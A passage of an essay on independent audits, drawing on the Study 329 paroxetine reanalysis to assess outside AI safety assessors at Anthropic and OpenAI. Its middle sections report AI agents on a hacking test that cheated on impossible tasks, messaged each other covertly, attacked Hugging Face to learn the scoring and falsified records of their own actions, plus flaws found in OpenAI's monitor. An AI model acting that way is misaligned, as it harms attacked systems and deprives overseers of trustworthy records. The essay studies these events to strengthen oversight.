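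*Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) reported the trial's results. Brown University's press release, *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), quotes Keller calling them "the first substantial evidence of a safe and effective treatment" with an antidepressant for this age group. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company had drafted the paper from a summary of the drug company's report, with limited input from the named authors. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported data on paroxetine's use in young people.

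GSK stood by the paper. In 2013, researchers campaigning to correct misreported trials asked the company whether it would publish a new version, and it did not offer one. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) then reanalysed the trial using the company's full report, its data on individual patients and some of the forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress.

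They found no significant benefit from either drug. Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, on a scale from 0 to 52. The company's written plan for the trial had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. About 67% of patients responded to paroxetine and 55% to the placebo, which was also not a significant difference.

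The team's calculations matched those in the company's report, but the two disagreed about which outcomes should count. The protocol named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did not do significantly better on any of them. All the significant results in the 2001 paper came from four outcomes that the protocol did not mention. According to the company's report, staff had planned these about two months before they learned which patients had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan and received none.

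Testing extra outcomes creates the same problem as publishing the best of ten attempts. The company's report tested 28 outcomes. If these were independent and the drug had no effect, there would be a 76% chance of at least one "significant" difference. Measures of depression overlap a good deal, so the true chance was lower, but probably still far above 5%. Outsiders could spot this problem from the protocol and the company's report, without any patient records.

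### What recoding changed about harm

The patient records mattered more for side effects. The table gives the number of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour according to each source.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The company's report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

If paroxetine had no effect on such behaviour, a difference from placebo at least as large as the paper's would arise by chance about 21% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. For a difference at least as large as the re-analysis found, the figure is about 2%. The new count therefore turned a difference readers could reasonably dismiss into one they should take seriously. Le Noury and colleagues did not run such tests because they knew of no valid way to interpret them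 for side effects.

The count rose from 7 to 11 because the re-analysis team recoded events described in the company's report and included events that happened while patients were coming off the drug. Doctors in the trial had described each event in their own words, which the company then translated into standard terms. Its coding system could label suicidal behaviour "emotional lability", which suggests moodiness. The re-analysis team went back to the doctors' words and coded them with MedDRA, the dictionary that drug regulators now use. The coders did not know which drug each patient had taken.

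In the original forms of the 31 paroxetine patients it checked, the team found 23 further events that nobody had copied into the company's lists, 12 of them psychiatric. The team also changed some of the recorded reasons for leaving the trial. The company's report listed no paroxetine withdrawals for suicidal behaviour in the main phase, while the re-analysis listed five. The report had put six paroxetine withdrawals under the vague heading of intercurrent illness.

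Other differences came from how the 2001 paper presented its figures. It left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients. It also counted psychiatric events together with headaches and dizziness as "nervous system" events, of which there were 115 with paroxetine and 65 with the placebo. Excluding the headaches and dizziness leaves 61 and 15, which raises the per-patient rate with paroxetine from 1.7 to 3.8 times the placebo rate. Readers could have seen this if the paper had listed psychiatric events separately.

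### Doubts about the re-analysis

The re-analysis team had interests of its own. Healy, who helped to code the side effects, was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini, another team member, to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. The team acknowledged that some of its members had come together because of doubts about the 2001 paper. Replying to the original researchers' objections in Mad in America's *Study 329*, it conceded that "we, like everyone, are subject to the unwitting influence of our bias". Coding side effects without knowing which treatment each patient received reduces the scope for such bias, and so does publishing the data.

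The work also had technical weaknesses. The team checked the forms of only 93 patients, or 34%, and chose mostly those who had left the trial early, so nobody knows how many events are missing for the rest. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms it checked. One person reviewed all these forms and a second reviewed the coding, but the team did not measure how often they agreed. The team named three cases of suicidal or self-injuring behaviour whose coding was especially open to question. If all three were in the paroxetine group and another coder left them out, the 2% above would become about 10%.

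The totals also seem to contain a mistake. Le Noury and colleagues say the company reported 338 side effects with paroxetine, compared with 481 in the re-analysis. But the categories they list for the company's report add up to 459. The 338 apparently leaves out a category called "other", which the corresponding total for imipramine includes. If so, recoding added only 22 events, not 143. The figures for suicidal behaviour don't depend on this total, but the apparent mistake is a reason not to treat a re-analysis as final either.

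Later evidence supports the conclusion about benefit better than the one about harm. In *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents*, the drug again did no better than placebo on the main outcomes. Suicidal behaviour was more common with paroxetine, at 4.4% against 2.1%, but the numbers were small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Campaigners chose Study 329 because they already suspected misreporting, so it can't show how often a re-analysis would overturn a published result. Le Noury's team cites a broader comparison of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs, in which the journal articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths that appeared in summaries of the same trials. Omissions like these may be common, though they do not always change a study's conclusion.

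### How far the evidence applies to AI

Gujarat's auditors were qualified, could enter the factories and used the same measuring methods as the colleges, yet they often reported false results. This is a good reason to doubt that expertise, certification and access will be enough to make AI audits reliable. But false reporting is probably a smaller problem in AI audits. Gujarat had around 40 audit firms competing on price, and some apparently sold reports without doing the work. AI assessors are fewer and better known, and some take no payment from developers, though they still need the developers' goodwill to get access.

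Repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI safety tests. A college could return to a factory after ten days, measure the same pollutant in the same way, and treat its own reading as correct. AI safety tests have no agreed method of measurement, so two careful assessors can get different results. A bonus for matching a second assessor's result could encourage both to use the same weak test.

Planting faults would be a better way to judge accuracy. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat, because pollution varies enough by itself. In AI, a regulator could train hidden faults into some of the models it gives assessors, and judge the assessors by how many they find.

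Random assignment would also need adjusting for AI. It requires enough qualified auditors to choose from, and auditors need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo's team suggests assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial audits, and the same would make sense for AI. More honest reports might not make developers safer unless bad results had consequences. The factories in Gujarat that cut their pollution were those most likely to face severe penalties.

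Study 329 applies more directly to AI in one respect, because transcripts of safety tests are fixed records, like the patients' forms, and a developer can keep them after replacing the model. Outsiders could relabel the transcripts without knowing which model or training method produced each one. Their labels could change a result considerably, since a developer might record as "tool error" what an outsider would call sabotage. A dated list of planned tests and pass marks would take even less work to check. Outsiders could see from GSK's protocol that four outcomes were new, but they can't make the same comparison for gpt-oss because OpenAI's thresholds are private.

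But old records contain only what somebody looked for. Doctors in Study 329 asked patients an open question about whether they felt different, so the forms probably miss problems that patients were too embarrassed to mention. Similarly, relabelling transcripts cannot show what a model would have done in a harder test. The auditor would need to run that test on the model itself, so the developer would have to keep a working copy of the version it tested.

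The form of access matters too. GSK let the team view about 77,000 pages through a remote system that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. Reading a third of the forms took about 1,000 hours. An auditor who spent a minute on each AI transcript could read 60,000 in that time, about 0.01% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched for signs of internet access. AI auditors would therefore need to search, sort and annotate the records with their own software.

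The corrected account of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the original paper and nearly two years after GSK approved the team's plan for the analysis. Doctors could still use it, because paroxetine was the same drug in 2015 as in 2001. An AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times in those two years. To influence a decision about release, auditors would need the transcripts, the list of planned tests and a copy of the model before the developer announced its results.

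## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the new audit rules

Outside investigators were at OpenAI's offices about two weeks after the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. By contrast, the team that re-analysed Study 329 did not see the drug company's records until more than a decade after the trial.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, where they hoped to learn how the test's scoring worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and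 Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what the agents did and why.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they hid what they did. Six resembled questions METR had proposed the day before for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question was sensible, given the impossible tasks, though a "yes" would also shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

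The investigators were originally to spend two days on site. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data were still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and supplied a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

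The extra visits let the investigators correct at least one misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a project stage, but it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others.

Three people couldn't have read all this material in six days. Many of the agents under investigation had run for days, and spending even an hour on each transcript would have taken 1,300 hours. The investigators therefore had other AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. They call these agents "often-unreliable", and Greenblatt wrote on X that he had half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He added that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the ones they were analyzing. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models OpenAI had been testing,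 although the main one involved was a different internal model. The two sets of agents may therefore have shared some blind spots.

The report gives examples of how much the AI analysis could miss. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. Another search found 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. But it missed the falsification by the agent that had started the message board, so Wijk and colleagues think the true share is somewhat higher. All the falsifications they saw were small trials, but they could not rule out larger ones, which might be harder to detect.

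Such tampering is a problem for any audit that relies on transcripts, because some of these agents could change what their records showed. Before relying on transcripts, an auditor would need to check them against logs that the agents could not alter.

### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation's scope excluded both, as well as how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigators also could not run new tests on the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

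OpenAI wrote a separate report on the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job, so their work was an independent investigation and not an audit of OpenAI's account. They had far better access than most reviewers get. Their work is hard to place on Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance, because six days is shorter than the lowest level requires, but a thousand or more unredacted transcripts is more than an auditor would normally see at that level.

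OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The investigators also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, but like the auditors in Gujarat, the investigators had a reason to want the company to invite them again.

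A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access America's National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. That is a demanding standard, because the board is a public body with legal powers, and an airline cannot decide which dates the board may examine.

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a different exercise, a test of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers had no right to reveal on their own whether it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed every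 vulnerability that affected its safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, so only OpenAI has checked them.

### The terms agreed since

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

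Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe three tiers of access at Anthropic, with only METR in the highest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any one OpenAI agreement. thezvi quotes the announcements about the others, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also reports some of the restrictions. The first table compares what the assessors can see, with a dash where there is no clear public information.

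| Assessor | People and time | Access | Conversations with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | Six people; 11 weeks for the first investigation | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague |
| Anthropic's middle tier | — | More than the lowest tier | — |
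| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | — | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow question | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models, saved copies from training, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses the staff |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Samples of copies, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — |
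| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models with their raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves the staff in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which the announcement does not define | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The second table shows who pays, how much say the developer has over the assessor's team, and what the assessor can publish.

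| Assessor | Payment | Developer's say over the team | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None | Anthropic chose METR | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| Anthropic's middle tier | Varies | Anthropic chooses the organisation | No approval needed; the same kind of redactions |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Varies | Anthropic chooses the organisation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
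| Apollo at OpenAI | — | OpenAI chose Apollo | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | None, under METR's general policy | OpenAI chose METR | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI approves each person | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
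| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | OpenAI chose Goodfire | Goodfire will publish findings as the work proceeds |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to an external audit. The main gap in METR's access is information about model architecture, which Anthropic withholds because METR's staff may also work with competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share this information, after an internal check, when the risk assessment requires it.

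SecureBio has much weaker terms, though its job arguably needs strong ones. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, the report that disclosed the eleven-month gap in the filters. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after this review. A trial period is reasonable for an organisation that has yet to show it can handle secrets on this scale, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic in the review that decides whether it moves up.

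Transluce's agreement will let its staff test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but, unusually, bars them from publishing any results about such models. If testers found that a released model deceived its users in 2% of tests and an internal one did so in 20%, the public report could include only the 2% figure. The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI would get both figures, which is much better than nobody seeing them. But if METR had worked at Anthropic under these terms, the public would have learned much less about the acceleration in AI research, which was clear only when unreleased models were included.

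Transluce can at least describe many of the limits on its work. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or directly to the board committee. Its final report will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the standard for evaluators that SecureBio helped to write.

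Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish information from an interview with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule could be useful because one employee may be wrong, and a company is more likely to check an answer it has to put on record. A written question from METR led Anthropic to discover its mistake about training pressure in 2025. However, OpenAI also chooses whom Apollo can interview, so an employee who knows about an abandoned test might never meet the assessors.

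Goodfire's project is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use Goodfire's tools to find and fix problems in training. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and notes a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of its independence. Even so, the project fits what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders add their skills to the developer's work without checking it.

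### Four claims about subversion

Apollo's plan shows how assessors can break a broad claim into parts they can check. OpenAI would presumably like to say that its models don't covertly work against the company, or that it would notice if they did. No single test can establish that. Apollo will examine four narrower claims, which thezvi quotes and which are listed in the first column below. The other two columns illustrate what an auditor might look for and are not Apollo's published methods.

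| Claim | Useful evidence | A finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training tasks, scoring rules and copies saved during training | Tasks in which deceiving the grader earned a higher score |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) do not elicit subversion | OpenAI's test results and new tests by Apollo | Sabotage in a scenario OpenAI had not tried |
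| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Transcripts of real work inside the company | An attempt that staff had recorded as an ordinary bug |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The chain of thought in known cases of subversion | Sabotage preceded by innocent-looking reasoning |

The division keeps a good result on one question from being taken as an answer to another. A model that passed every test might still have learned during training that cheating is rewarded, as the late copy of o3 appears to have done. A flaw in the training also wouldn't prove that a model had ever misbehaved in use.

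The claims aren't independent, however. As with the 300 clean trials in the earlier example, finding no attempts during internal use shows much less if OpenAI's methods detect only a small share of attempts. Apollo will cover internal use and detectability in one report, which should make it easier to see how one affects the other.

"Detectable" also needs a more precise definition. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often wrote openly that their actions were out of scope, and investigators later found examples easily. But the attack lasted from 11 July until Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Reasoning that somebody can understand weeks later may be enough for an audit, but a monitor has to notice it within minutes or hours to stop an attack.

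Apollo Research has argued that outsiders also need access to a model's internals, because a model that recognises a test without saying so may behave well only during the test. According to the published description of Apollo's OpenAI project, it will provide saved models and tools for independent testing, but the description doesn't make clear how far Apollo will be able to examine or alter the models' internal activity.

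METR's first assessment at OpenAI will focus on misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than what METR proposed in October. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed to follow the summer exercise with a monitor assessment, a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

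Most of the results are still to come. METR's review of 5 November, published with a companion report on Anthropic's pace of research, was the first from its employee-like access at Anthropic. On 23 November, the review was still the newest item on METR's list of publications. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March, though one of its two reports could appear sooner.

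### The dispute over access and publication

OpenAI's November agreements do not yet fulfil Altman's September promise, if he promised to match the access Anthropic had offered. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." thezvi points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. But he welcomes the agreements, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI may still fulfil the promise later.

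Mother Jones objects more strongly, arguing that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine and can give each of them different terms. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.) OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff is easier to defend than its power to choose the evidence, because a company can reasonably check for security risks and conflicts of interest before letting someone work on site. It would be a problem if OpenAI used this power to exclude a capable critic, and outsiders could detect that only if OpenAI published its reason for each refusal.

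Reuters reported in October, before Anthropic or OpenAI had announced its terms, that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Another described the central difficulty, which is that a detail a company regards as valuable intellectual property may also be needed to judge the risk. The size of the training run affected by OpenAI's grading error is one such detail.

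CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedded assessors.

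Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. Outsiders can't tell without seeing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will say less in interviews. OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with assessors and promising not to punish them for it. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, as Anthropic had done for the pilot risk report.

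### The case for confidentiality

The companies have real reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Some details of dangerous capabilities could help criminals, and information about training methods or the amount of computing power behind a model could help competitors. Several of the assessors work with more than one developer. Anthropic deals with this partly by separating METR's six embedded staff from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what those six see.

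METR has had security problems of its own. METR (2026) disclosed that in March a researcher's software was accidentally exposed to the public internet for several days, and attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public models. Attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, though some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle.

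These incidents justify strict security more than developer control over assessors' conclusions. The stolen key gave access only to models that anybody could pay to use, and METR itself published an account of the failures. In OpenAI's summer exercise, researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. Rules like these reduce the risk of a leak without affecting what an assessor may conclude. A short list of forbidden details agreed in advance can protect secrets in the published report, while letting an assessor say that a redaction weakens the evidence for a finding, as METR can at Anthropic.

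Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The law requires banks to accept these examiners, and a bank can't choose a different regulator if it dislikes their report. Anthropic selected METR and could decline to renew the arrangement, though it would be hard to do that quietly after inviting other developers to follow its example.

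### Who pays, and how many assessors there are

Nonprofit assessors that refuse fees, as METR does, still need money and computing power. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is a lot for a nonprofit, and it makes METR less dependent on any developer's goodwill.

Free computing is still important. The Hugging Face investigators used $400,000 worth of credits in six days, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire audit at their lowest level. At that rate, an eleven-week investigation of 55 working days would use about $3.7 million worth. Most investigations won't need that much, but few small organisations could pay for one that did. A developer that supplies the credits can also slow an investigation by limiting how fast the assessors may use them, though OpenAI raised the limits when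 the investigators asked.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics also question METR's independence from Anthropic because the company has connections to the AI safety movement from which METR came. Shared beliefs could lead assessors to overlook the same things as the company, or to exaggerate dangers that both already worry about. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, so the connection evidently hasn't guaranteed the company METR's support.

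Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

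Accenture would fail that test. Its role also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement, as Clubic describes it, that evaluators should not depend financially on Anthropic. Anthropic says that in the long run the government or a dedicated fund should pay evaluators. In the meantime, a large consulting company can supply many more people than METR or Apollo, and its work may well find faults worth fixing. But its endorsement of a disputed safety result should count for less than METR's.

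The shortage of assessors may limit audits as much as the shortage of money. One organisation, METR, has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, investigated the Hugging Face incident and tested both companies' monitoring. It now has six people working inside Anthropic while it prepares two assessments at OpenAI. The same few organisations could not supply a team of six to every leading developer.

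### What the rules require

The companies agreed to all of these arrangements voluntarily. The White House accord, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary, so a regulator can't fine a company for breaking it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices.

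It also sets a low standard. An assessment of "safety practices" could check only whether a company follows its own policy, without checking its safety results. Suppose the invented developer whose training method cut deception from 12% to 2% has a policy that requires a deception test and a manager's approval before release. An auditor can confirm that both happened and give the company the highest rating, but the 2% could still be wrong because the test was weak or the team had left out four unsuccessful runs.

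Even an auditor with the right question may lack a good method. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results mean much outside the exact test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less accurate when evaluators test groups of agents rather than single models. The Hugging Face incident involved hundreds of agents, and its investigators had the same difficulty. A legal duty to hire an auditor would not solve this problem, though it could create steady demand for better methods.

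The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the accord. Signing it is voluntary, but companies sign to show that they meet duties in the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code calls for signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

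These outside evaluations test the model itself, so they could contradict a developer's published safety result. But the code doesn't require the evaluators to rerun the developer's own test or look for missing runs. The results go mainly to the EU's regulator, and the public may see only a summary. A developer could therefore follow the code in full without anyone checking the 2%.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification would be voluntary. Each body's standards would determine whether certification covered a particular safety result, and bodies competing for developers' business might set lenient standards, as Gujarat's auditors did in practice. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with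 a state agency from 2027 before carrying out audits that state law requires, and to follow rules on independence. It would not itself require any developer to undergo an audit. The bill could make conflicts of interest easier to spot, but enrolment might not prevent lenient audits, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too.

The wording of the auditor's task matters just as much for other state audit measures, such as Illinois' SB 315. If a law requires the auditor to check only whether a developer followed its published safety framework, the auditor can do this with policies, meeting records and interviews. To check a claim like the fall from 12% to 2%, the auditor would need a legal right to see every run and to repeat the test on the model that customers use.
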